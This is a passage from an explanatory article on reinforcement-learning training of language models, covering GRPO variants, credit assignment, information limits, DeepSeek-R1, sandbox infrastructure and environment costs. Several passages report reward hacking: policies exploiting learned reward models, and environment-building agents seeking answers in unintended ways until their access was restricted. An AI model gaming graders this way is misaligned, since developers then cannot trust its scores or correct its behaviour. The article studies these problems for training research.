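The same formula covers imitation. Wang and colleagues describe each training method by the number that multiplies ∇log π for each token. This number is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning, 1 or 0 in rejection sampling, and the advantage, which can be negative, in GRPO.

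### Using the same rollouts more than once

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so developers often make several updates from each batch. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on an openly published training system, describes 16 updates per batch. After the first update, the weights no longer match those that produced the rollouts. The software corrects for this with a ratio *r*, each token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Calculating *r* is one reason the harness has to record a probability for every token.

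A ratio far from 1 means that the model has changed a lot since it produced the rollouts, so they are a poor guide to its present behaviour. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method from which GRPO borrows this part, limits the ratio's effect. With *A* for the advantage, the quantity to maximise for each token is

min(*r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*)

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit, and ε is usually 0.2. Take a token in a passing rollout that had a probability of 0.40 when the model sampled it. Once its probability reaches 0.48, the ratio is 1.2 and the expression stops growing, so the token contributes nothing more to the update. In a failing rollout, the downward push stops at 0.32. Neither value is a hard limit, because all tokens share the same weights and updates for other tokens can carry this one further. If the probability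 has moved the wrong way, say to 0.30 in the passing rollout, the "min" selects the unclipped term and the upward push continues.

GRPO's original objective, like InstructGPT's, also penalizes the model for drifting from a fixed reference model. *DAPO* drops this penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway.

### Tasks that always or never succeed

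If all eight rollouts fail, the group mean is 0, so every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The advantages are also 0 if all eight pass, because every reward again equals the mean. The model learns nothing from such a group, however many tokens it generated.

For a task that the model never solves, no choice of baseline would help. Every reward in the policy gradient is 0, so the gradient is 0 too. For a task that it always solves, the expected reward is already at its maximum. A task with a pass rate of 2 per cent is different, because its gradient isn't zero, but a small group will usually miss the rare success. If the rollouts are independent and each passes with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* contains both passes and failures is

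1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*

At *p* = 0.02, the chance of a mixed group is about 15 per cent with 8 rollouts and 73 per cent with 64. At *p* = 0.25, it is already 90 per cent with 8. However, 64 rollouts of one task at *p* = 0.02 yield 0.73 mixed groups on average, while 8 rollouts of each of 8 such tasks yield about 1.19 for the same number of attempts. A developer with plenty of hard tasks may therefore get more mixed groups by using small groups.

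Those mixed groups are also less accurate. Bay and Yearick calculated how many rollouts GRPO needs for its average update to reach 95 per cent of the size it would have with an unlimited group. A task with a 50 per cent pass rate needs 11, and one with a 5 per cent pass rate needs 69. They also applied their formula to recorded success rates on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, and found that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be unanimous. That share depends on the model as well as the problems. It is one reason builders look for tasks the current model solves some of the time.

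Discarding unanimous groups introduces a bias, which *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses. If the true pass rate is 2 per cent, a group of eight that survives the filter still has at least one pass, so its mean is at least 0.125. The software therefore compares a successful rollout with a baseline at least six times the true pass rate, and understates how unusual the success was. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the advantages but doesn't remove this bias.

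### What PPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO change

PPO gets its baseline from a second neural network, the value network, which predicts the expected reward from the text so far. PPO can therefore work with one rollout per task, and its baseline can change during a rollout. However, the value network is another large model to train and hold in memory. Wang and colleagues count four models in memory at once when developers use PPO with human feedback: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. GRPO removes the value network and uses the computation for extra rollouts instead.

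Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", still subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A rollout's direction, ∇log π, is the set of weight changes that would make it more probable. Bay and Yearick prove that for pass/fail rewards, the GRPO update from a group equals the average direction of the passing rollouts minus that of the failing ones, with the difference multiplied by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO multiplies the same difference by the standard deviation squared.

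| Passes out of 8 | GRPO advantage of a pass | GRPO advantage of a failure | GRPO multiplier | Dr. GRPO multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes GRPO's division by the standard deviation as a bias that makes the update largest for tasks the model almost always passes or almost always fails. That is true of single rollouts, since a lone success among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, but the multiplier for the group as a whole is still largest for an even split. GRPO does give lopsided groups more relative weight than Dr. GRPO does. Going from four passes in eight to one cuts the GRPO multiplier by a third and the Dr. GRPO multiplier by more than half.

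Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Dr. GRPO optimizes the average pass rate, whereas GRPO (for large groups) optimizes the average of 2 arcsin √*p*, which rises steeply when *p* is near 0 or 1, so GRPO gives more weight to a gain from 2 to 3 per cent than to one from 50 to 51. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 tasks, each reduced to a single success probability, GRPO raised success rates on the hardest tasks while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The simulation confirms the algebra, but it can't show which method trains a better language model, because training a language model on one task affects its performance on others.

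Dr. GRPO also changes how a rollout's length affects training. GRPO averages over the tokens within each rollout before it averages over rollouts. A failing rollout of 10,000 tokens receives the same total penalty as one of 1,000, so each of its tokens is penalized a tenth as much. This can encourage the model to write longer responses when it fails. *What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO when responses keep getting longer without getting more accurate.

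DAPO, the method that the *DAPO* report introduced, keeps the division by the standard deviation and makes four other changes to GRPO:

- It averages over all tokens in the group at once, so a token counts the same in a long rollout as in a short one.
- It raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. With the usual limit, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its push stops, while a token at 0.9 has no effective ceiling. The ByteDance team had seen the model's responses become nearly identical early in training, and wanted to give unlikely tokens more room.
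- It discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full. If 44 per cent of groups were unanimous, this would take about 1.8 times as many groups.
- It phases in the penalty for overlong responses. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to a full point at 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. In the team's view, a sudden penalty at the cut-off could punish sound reasoning just for its length.

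The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, an openly published model, and tested it on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition. Plain GRPO reached 30 per cent and the full method 50 per cent. The largest gain, from 42 to 50, came from resampling unanimous groups, while averaging over tokens added only one point. The team added the changes one after another, so each gain depends on the changes already in place and could differ with another order or another model.

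### One score for thousands of tokens

A rollout may contain thousands of tokens, and GRPO gives all of them the same advantage. If a passing rollout spent three turns reading irrelevant files, the tokens for those turns get +1.73, as do the tokens for the repair. If a failing rollout found the right function but then made a wrong edit, the tokens for the search get −0.58. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem.

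GRPO relies on comparing rollouts to work out which actions deserve credit. Suppose two of eight rollouts pass, with an advantage of 1.73 each, and six fail, with an advantage of −0.58 each. If all eight begin with the same search command, their advantages add up to zero (2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58), so the command becomes neither more nor less likely. If both passing rollouts begin with the search but only three of the failing ones do, the total is about +1.73, and the command becomes more likely.

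Training also reinforces phrases that appear in passing rollouts by coincidence. If both passing rollouts and one failing rollout open with "Let me think", the total for that phrase is about +2.89, so training reinforces it more than the search, although it had nothing to do with the repair. Across many groups, useless habits should appear about equally often in passes and failures, so their totals should cancel out. Longer rollouts make the problem worse because they contain more tokens that can coincide with success, while the number of scores stays the same.

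PPO's value network can assign credit more precisely. Suppose it predicts a 20 per cent chance of success until the model makes the right edit and 80 per cent afterwards, and the rollout then passes. In one setting of PPO, each token's advantage is the change it causes in the prediction. The edit gets +0.6, the final step gets +0.2 for confirming the success, and everything else gets 0. These advantages are only as accurate as the predictions, and the network has to learn to judge a half-finished repair.

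Process rewards, which score intermediate steps separately, run into the same difficulty. A programmer who reads half a solution often can't tell whether it will work. *RAPID* (2025) uses only a final score, citing DeepSeek's experience that it is hard to predict whether a partial answer is on the right track.

### At most one bit per rollout

One score for a long rollout is also very little information. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford worked out how little in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. A pass/fail score with pass rate *p* carries, on average,

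*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

This reaches its maximum of 1 at *p* = 0.5. It is 0.81 at a pass rate of 25 per cent and 0.14 at 2 per cent. The eight date-parser scores together carry at most about 6.5 bits.

Ord compared this with pretraining, where the model learns from every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can predict most tokens fairly well, so he estimated a realistic figure of around 3 bits. For reinforcement learning, he assumed that early models such as o1 typically reasoned for 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents on tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guessed a million tokens per rollout, or less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concluded that reinforcement learning offers between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as pretraining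 for the same computation. The token counts are his guesses, since the leading laboratories don't publish theirs, but the gap would still be very large if they were wrong by a factor of ten.

Ord cautions that this result is an upper limit on what a model could learn, and that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. He also notes that information varies in usefulness. Knowing whether a software repair worked, for example, is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

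*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post whose author calls it speculative, develops that last caveat into a reply. It argues that most of the bits in pretraining concern word choice, which has little to do with whether a task succeeds, so the relevant part of that huge signal is hard to find. On this view, reinforcement learning can work with a tiny signal because every bit of a reward concerns success, which leaves little noise.

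Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They reasoned that if reinforcement learning supplies only a few relevant bits, a very small change to a model should be enough to store them. They froze the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained 13 added numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Training with GRPO raised accuracy on a set of school-level word problems from 76 to 91 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83 per cent. With 120 numbers, GRPO reached 95 per cent and supervised fine-tuning reached 84 per cent.

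This supports both Ord's premise that the method conveys few bits and the reply that few bits can be enough. It doesn't show that 26 bytes can hold a new skill. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, so the small update may mostly have brought out an existing ability. The supervised runs also trained on the dataset's solutions rather than the model's own, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

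Another reply is that a pretrained model already gives useful actions a fair probability, so the reward only has to select among behaviours the model produces unaided. A rare success is also more informative than the average suggests. At a pass rate of 2 per cent, a single pass provides 5.6 bits, though only one attempt in 50 passes on average. According to the blog post, imitating the model's own successful rollouts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gets a training signal from every token. If so, the number of bits can't determine which method works better. The post acknowledges that the shortage of bits still matters when the model has much to learn. Reinforcement learning couldn't teach a language from scratch, and developers often train a model on examples of agents at work first so that some of its rollouts succeed.

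More detailed scores could carry more information. Ord points out that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) compares exact-match and graded rewards on a word-categorisation task where success was rare. The exact-match reward stayed near zero for 100,000 episodes, while a graded score for closeness in meaning rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. The model got better at what the graded score measures, but it may not have produced more exact matches. When a model sometimes completes a task, all-or-nothing rewards may work better than partial credit, as Hugging Face found with Wordle and Sudoku.

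The one-bit ceiling follows from the definition of information, and it follows from the policy gradient that a task the model always fails produces no update. Neither result determines how much a model improves per bit, or whether practice on one task helps with another. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning produces deep skill in the areas it targets and little breadth beyond them. The update also depends only on the grader's score, so it makes a wrong result more likely whenever the grader accepts it.

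In a second essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's published benchmark results that developers must increase the computation for reinforcement learning 10,000-fold to get the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in computation at the time of use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes his framing as useful but says the data on scaling reinforcement learning is limited.

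## What developers and environment builders report: scale and cost

If a rollout yields at most one bit, a developer needs many rollouts, and something has to grade each one. A run that draws 512 tasks at every training step and collects 16 rollouts of each produces 512 × 16 × 200 = 1,638,400 rollouts in 200 steps. At five minutes each, grading them by hand would take about 137,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for 68 people. Developers train at this scale. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on two openly published models, gives a batch size of 8,192 with 16 rollouts per task, which is 512 tasks per step if the batch size counts rollouts.

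### Why automatic graders allow so many rollouts

Speed is the obvious advantage of an automatic grader. A few lines of code can compare an answer with a stored number in a fraction of a second, so each additional grade takes almost no compute. Software tasks can take more time and compute to grade because the grader may have to start a container and run a long series of tests.

Consistency matters as much, because the update depends on differences between rollouts of the same task. People who grade answers often disagree, as InstructGPT's contractors did. If two rollouts reach the same answer but one person passes the first and another fails the second, the update wrongly favours the first rollout's tokens. A program that checks for 408 gives both the same grade. The program can still be wrong, and a consistent error does more harm than a random one because collecting more rollouts doesn't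 average it out.

Third, a developer can reuse the grader as the model changes. The grader is written for the task, so it can score answers unlike any its author had seen. Human rankings apply only to the particular answers that were ranked, and the model no longer writes those answers after a few hundred updates.

A learned reward model is also cheap and consistent, but harder to reuse because it was trained on an earlier model's answers. Its scores may become unreliable as the policy's answers become less like those. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had seen this happen and chose simpler graders for its best-known model.

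### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1 without describing its tasks or graders. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1's tasks, graders, training settings and cost.

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO to the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base. It skipped supervised fine-tuning because its researchers suspected that imitating human reasoning would limit what the model tried. The reward gave equal weight to two rules, neither of which checked whether the reasoning made sense. One checked accuracy, by comparing a mathematical answer with a stored one or by running a program against test cases. The other checked that the model had placed its reasoning between a pair of markers.

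The questions needed answers that such rules could grade. The team listed about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bug repairs, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Contest websites often keep their test cases private, so for 7,655 contest problems used elsewhere in the project, the team had an older model write programs that generate tests. It discarded tests that correct solutions failed, then selected tests that incorrect solutions failed.

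Guo and colleagues wrote that they didn't use a neural reward model on reasoning tasks because they had seen policies learn to exploit such models in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model in response would have taken more computation and complicated the process. An appendix shows this exploitation in a run with a reward model for helpfulness, where the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on programming contests fell.

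R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million graded answers. The paper also describes the run as 1.6 passes through the questions, which would be only a little over two million answers given the questions it lists, so the two descriptions don't quite match. Even the lower figure is far more than people could have graded during the 198-hour run.

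On AIME 2024, R1-Zero's accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its responses grew longer although no rule rewarded length, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on and surged after step 8,000. At step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum response length, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The surge in "wait" may therefore be partly due to the new limit as well as the reward.

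The model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, the team first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added 200,000 examples on subjects such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them. A last round of reinforcement learning used rules to grade reasoning and reward models to grade helpfulness and safety. To limit exploitation of the preference-based rewards, the team used them only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

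That last round raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat, from 62.1 to 87.6 per cent. AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1 to 79.8 per cent, because rule-based training had already produced most of the gain in mathematics. R1 improved much less in software engineering than in mathematics. It solved 49.2 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, against 42.0 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model. Guo and colleagues explained that they had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering because the tests took too long to run.

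Training R1-Zero cost $202,000 and the whole project cost $294,000, assuming each GPU rents for $2 per hour. These figures exclude the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base and the preliminary experiments on a smaller model. R1-Zero produced 5.3 million answers during training, so each rollout cost about four cents, which covers writing the answer, grading it and updating the weights.

The AIME result compares one model before and after training, so it can't separate the effect of the rules from the effects of the questions, the longer responses or what the base model had already learned. The team filtered test questions out of its data but warned that reworded copies might remain. R1-Zero also scored 88.1 per cent on a Chinese olympiad held after the base model's data cutoff, compared with 43.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which is better evidence against memorisation. Controlled experiments are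 needed to determine whether such training adds new abilities or brings out existing ones.

### What developers count

In the spring of 2026, NVIDIA published *Nemotron 3 Super*, a report on a model it trained on 21 environments and 37 datasets. An environment here is a kind of task with its own scoring method. The environments cover formal proofs, mathematics with and without a Python tool, science, long documents, puzzles, customer-service conversations, command-line work and resistance to prompts designed to bypass the model's safety training. Together they contain many thousands of tasks.

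In a guide for developers, NVIDIA calls the same 21 environments "verifiers" and reports about 1.2 million rollouts. Each step of the main stage used 256 tasks with 16 rollouts per task, or 4,096 rollouts, so 1.2 million would take about 290 steps. R1-Zero's count is higher, but each of its rollouts was a single answer, whereas some of NVIDIA's tasks involve tools and several turns. Rollout counts are therefore a poor measure of how much computation a run used.

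NVIDIA trained on all the environments at once because training on one alone had made the model much worse on other benchmarks. The exception was full software repairs, which had a separate stage because their rollouts were so slow that they would have delayed the rest of the training.

Some figures for other Chinese developers are second-hand. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) write that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. They also report that the software behind Moonshot's Kimi models can run more than 10,000 instances at once, which is a measure of capacity, not of the number of different tasks. For Alibaba's Qwen, they report that training after pretraining used about 5 per cent as much computation as pretraining itself. They believe environments bought from suppliers played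 a large part in the progress of Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, but offer no measurement.

DeepSeek has since published its own figures in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system that has run the sandboxes for training and evaluation from V3.2 to V4.1. In one week of early 2026, the system served 155,761 workspaces, each consisting of a task's code and the software it needs. The number of workspaces is close to the number of tasks, but it includes tasks used only for evaluation.

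| System | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 21 | kinds of task with their own scoring |
| Nemotron 3 Super | about 1.2 million | rollouts |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24,667 | coding tasks from GitHub |
| DeepSeek's sandbox system, one week | 155,761 | workspaces, for training and evaluation |
| DeepSeek's sandbox system, one day | about 3 million | sandboxes started |
| Kimi | over 10,000 | instances that can run at once |

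The table can't be used to rank the developers because each figure counts something different. It also can't include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google on equal terms, because they disclose much less about their training data. Most of what outsiders know about that data comes from analysts, journalists and suppliers.

### Running hundreds of thousands of sandboxes

One unit of DeepSeek's system, with about 160 machines, starts about 3 million sandboxes a day and has run over 380,000 at once. A single job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes within a short time, because the model can't begin a task until its sandbox exists.

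These sandboxes sit idle while the model writes its next command, and Huang and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of them used no more than 5 per cent of the processor capacity they had requested. DeepSeek therefore puts up to 3,200 containers on one machine. For security tasks it uses small virtual machines, with up to 800 on one physical machine. These isolate the agent more strongly because each runs its own copy of the operating system's core. Memory is a tighter limit than processor capacity, since an idle sandbox still has to keep its files and running programs.

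Copying the software for each task also takes time and storage. The environments in use during one week took up more than 130 terabytes, too much for any single machine, yet sandboxes in a sample read only 4 to 13 per cent of the files in their container images. DeepSeek's system fetches a file's data when a program first needs it. In a test with 8,192 containers, this cut the time to finish all the tasks from over an hour to about 35 minutes.

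DeepSeek uses the same machines to build environments. Huang and colleagues consider it impractical to build enough of them by hand, so agents do much of the work. An agent sets up the code and its supporting software in a sandbox, and the system saves the result as a starting point for later rollouts. A second system checks the quality. The agents that build environments may leave the reference answer behind, so they have separate accounts, and the system deletes leftover files before saving the environment. Agents have still looked for answers in unintended ways, so DeepSeek restricted their access to files and networks.

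Infrastructure failures can also produce misleading scores of zero. If a package server goes down, an agent may fail a task it would otherwise have completed. Huang and colleagues keep spare copies of such services partly for this reason. At NVIDIA, containers shared processes with the host machine, so an agent that tried to stop a stuck program by name could have shut down the training run. The engineers blocked those commands and returned a message suggesting safer ones.

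### Slow rollouts and stale policies

Rollouts in the same batch can take very different amounts of time. In DeepSeek's system, half of the containers lasted less than 17.4 minutes, but 1 per cent lasted more than three hours. If a batch of 4,096 rollouts followed that pattern, about 41 would run for more than three hours. Training software that waited for the whole batch would leave expensive GPUs idle for most of that time.

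Developers avoid the wait with asynchronous training, in which some GPUs generate rollouts continuously while others update the weights. For Nemotron 3 Super, finished rollouts went into a buffer. As soon as the buffer held a full batch, the training GPUs updated the weights and sent them to the generating GPUs, which switched to the new weights even in the middle of a rollout. Kourabi and Patel report that such mid-rollout updates can double the number of training steps in a given time.

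The drawback is that some rollouts come from a stale policy, an older version of the model than the one in training. A single rollout can contain tokens from several versions. The ratio *r* of new to old token probabilities corrects for part of the difference, but less reliably as the versions diverge. NVIDIA therefore kept the model on the generating GPUs at most one step behind the one in training and masked some tokens based on *r*.

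Other runs allow more. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports on five training runs, with limits ranging from two versions for questions about documents to eight for questions about charts. Two of the runs discard any group of rollouts that exceeds the limit, while the document run starts no new groups until the late one has caught up. Discarding is simple, but long rollouts are the most likely to be late, so the model may get less practice on the tasks that need the most work.

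Another job can also interrupt a long rollout by taking over its GPUs. In DeepSeek's earlier set-up, the harness ran inside the training job, so an interruption destroyed the harness but not the sandbox. The software then had to rebuild the harness's state from a log of commands. Since V4.1, the harness has run in the sandbox system, where it can pause until GPUs are available again.

Training without complete rollouts takes less compute. For Nemotron 3 Super's agent tasks, NVIDIA used a method called PivotRL, which starts from saved rollouts by a stronger model. It picks out turns where the model in training is uncertain about the next action, has that model choose one, and rewards choices similar to the stronger model's. Each attempt lasts one turn. However, the reward doesn't depend on whether the model completes the task, so a good action that differs from the stronger model's may get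 no reward.

### What environments cost to buy

Many environments come from outside suppliers, and most of their contracts are private. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed for their January 2026 newsletter said a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. An especially complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare.

A copy of an application costs extra. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a website copy at about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product as complex as the messaging service Slack. Spread over 300 tasks, the Slack copy would add about $1,000 to the cost of each. The buyer can reuse it for later models, which makes it cheaper in the long run.

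One founder described contracts worth $1 million or more per quarter, while a researcher at a newer laboratory had seen $300,000 to $500,000. Two founders independently estimated that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the supplier sell the same tasks to the buyer's competitors.

These figures are based on little data. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. The founder of such a company knows about only a handful of contracts and has an interest in what buyers think the normal price is. Suppliers may also not know how a laboratory uses their product. One founder could not tell how much customers used the tasks for reinforcement learning and how much they used them to produce examples for supervised fine-tuning.

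Figures for total spending are even less certain. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, but this doesn't establish that it spent that much. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI spends more on data overall than Anthropic but buys from fewer suppliers. They report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, which at $20,000 each would cost only $2 million per hundred.

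Computing costs far more than any of this. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, roughly double the year before. They expect computing to remain by far the larger expense even at Anthropic, a smaller company.

### What buyers ask for

The people Barber and Denain interviewed cared most about preventing reward hacking, which one founder said takes many rounds of checking. Their next concern was difficulty. Several wanted the current model to solve a task in at least 2 to 3 per cent of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. If it succeeds less often, a buyer can't tell whether the task is hard or impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer.

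Such a test will sometimes reject a usable task. If the true pass rate is 2 per cent, the model will fail all 64 attempts about 27 per cent of the time. One interviewee suggested buying a mixture of tasks, some with pass rates of 0 per cent, some 5 and some 30, because the model may learn to solve the hardest ones later in training.

Another suggestion, apparently one person's rule of thumb, was to retire a task once its pass rate reaches about 70 per cent. The theory doesn't require this. At 70 per cent, a group of eight rollouts still has a 94 per cent chance of containing both passes and failures, so the model can still learn from the task. The reason to retire it must be that a harder task would make better use of the same computation. NVIDIA was less strict with Nemotron 3 Super. Before training, it removed only the tasks that the model consistently got right, and sorted the others by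 difficulty.

The main constraint on suppliers is producing enough tasks of this quality. "Finding the experts isn't that hard," one founder said, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher worried about contractors who have a language model do their work. Another complained that many website copies were too buggy to use. One company's founder said it could earn more if it could make good tasks faster.

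Automatic production has its own quality problem. According to Kourabi and Patel, the makers of SWE-rebench, a collection of software tasks, started with 450,000 GitHub pull requests. They kept those that included tests and a clear description, had a language model write the installation instructions, and ran the tests before and after applying each fix. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty. Private code is another source of tasks, and Kourabi and Patel believe that some buyers acquire failed startups just for their repositories.

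Demand is also shifting. One founder expected rapid growth in demand for office tasks, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. One person thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and a founder explained that they are easy to make but the skill carries over less well to other work. The claim about skill carrying over is an impression from the market, and only a training experiment could test it.

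### How much computation does a task use?

Mechanize, a company that sells environments, has argued that labs should pay more for each task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate that a lab will spend $2,400 on compute for every task it trains on, and reason that saving money on the task itself would therefore be foolish.

The estimate starts from the company's experience in August 2025, when advanced tasks produced about 100,000 tokens per rollout. Epoch AI had found that such lengths were growing fivefold each year, so the essay assumes 500,000 tokens a year later. At $15 per million tokens, xAI's August 2025 price for Grok 4 output, one rollout costs $7.50. A group of 64 rollouts costs $480, and using the task five times across research and production runs brings the total to $2,400.

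Each step of the estimate is open to question. Erdil and colleagues attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but Guo and colleagues used 16, which would reduce the total to $600. The price of $15 is what a customer pays, including any profit. Erdil and colleagues defend it as an opportunity cost, since a laboratory could sell the same computing time, but that holds only if there are customers for it. An agent's transcript also contains tool results, which the model reads rather than writes, and providers usually charge less for text that a model reads. However, the total would be higher if it included the computation for updating the weights or assumed more than five uses.

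The $2,400 figure was also a forecast, though Barber and Denain quote it as current spending. With the 100,000 tokens typical when the essay appeared, the same calculation gives $480, close to the $500 that Erdil and colleagues called the least a laboratory should then spend per task. The kind of task affects the cost more than any of these corrections. R1-Zero's short, single-answer rollouts cost about four cents each, nearly 200 times less than the $7.50 in the essay.

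Even a correct estimate would show only how much computation a useless task would waste, not what a task is worth. A task may be useful despite a low price or have a faulty grader despite a high one. Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task and turn away from tasks that programs or low-paid contractors produce in bulk. Five months later, most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were still below that level.

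DeepSeek, by contrast, has agents build environments in large numbers. Its engineers point to the labour of building environments by hand, while Mechanize's founders point to the computation that poor tasks waste. To find out who is right, someone would have to spend equal budgets on a few expensive tasks and on many cheap ones, then compare the resulting models.

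## Experiments that vary compute, environments and harnesses

Several research teams have varied the amount of compute, the number of environments or the harness while holding the rest of the training as steady as they could. Most of these experiments use small, openly published models because each comparison needs several complete training runs.

### Compute: a curve with a ceiling

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) studies how performance grows with compute, using experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Most runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on math problems with checkable answers. The researchers held back 1,000 problems from the training set. After every 100 training steps, the model answered each of these problems 16 times, and the researchers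 plotted its average pass rate as one point on a curve.

A pass rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so a curve that rises forever can't be right. Khatri and colleagues fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the computation used so far, *R*(*C*) is the pass rate at that point and *R*₀ is the starting pass rate. *A* is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as computation grows without limit. *C*mid is the midpoint, the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain. *B* is the steepness. With a higher *B*, the pass rate climbs from near its starting value to near its ceiling over a narrower range of computation.

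In an invented example, a model starts at 30 per cent, has a ceiling of 60 per cent and reaches its midpoint at 2,000 GPU-hours:

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid, *B* = 1 | Sigmoid, *B* = 2 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 36.0% | 40.0% |
| 2,000 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 4,000 | 50.0% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| 16,000 | 56.7% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| 64,000 | 59.1% | 60.0% | 70.0% |

The last column shows a log-linear fit, in which every doubling of computation adds the same number of points, here five. It matches the *B* = 1 curve exactly at the first three amounts of computation, but by 64,000 GPU-hours it is 11 points too high. A log-linear fit can thus describe the middle of a run well but predict poorly when extended. With a sigmoid, the ceiling is hard to estimate from the data until the curve has begun to flatten.

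Khatri and colleagues tested their predictions by training past the point where they had fitted the curves. They fitted the curve for the 8-billion-weight model to its first 50,000 GPU-hours and then trained to 100,000. For Scout, a larger model from Meta's Llama 4 family, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and trained to 45,000. Both runs stayed close to the predicted curves. These tests cover a two- to threefold increase in computation, which is small by industry standards. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning computation between OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3, and Ord's estimate of how well reinforcement learning scales involves a 10,000-fold increase.

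### What raises the ceiling and what only saves time

The fitted curve can separate changes that raise the performance ceiling from changes that only help the model reach it sooner. The two are easy to confuse in a short run. When Khatri and colleagues raised the maximum response length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model improved more slowly at first but had a higher ceiling. Larger batches had the same effect. A developer who compared these settings with little compute would have chosen the worse one.

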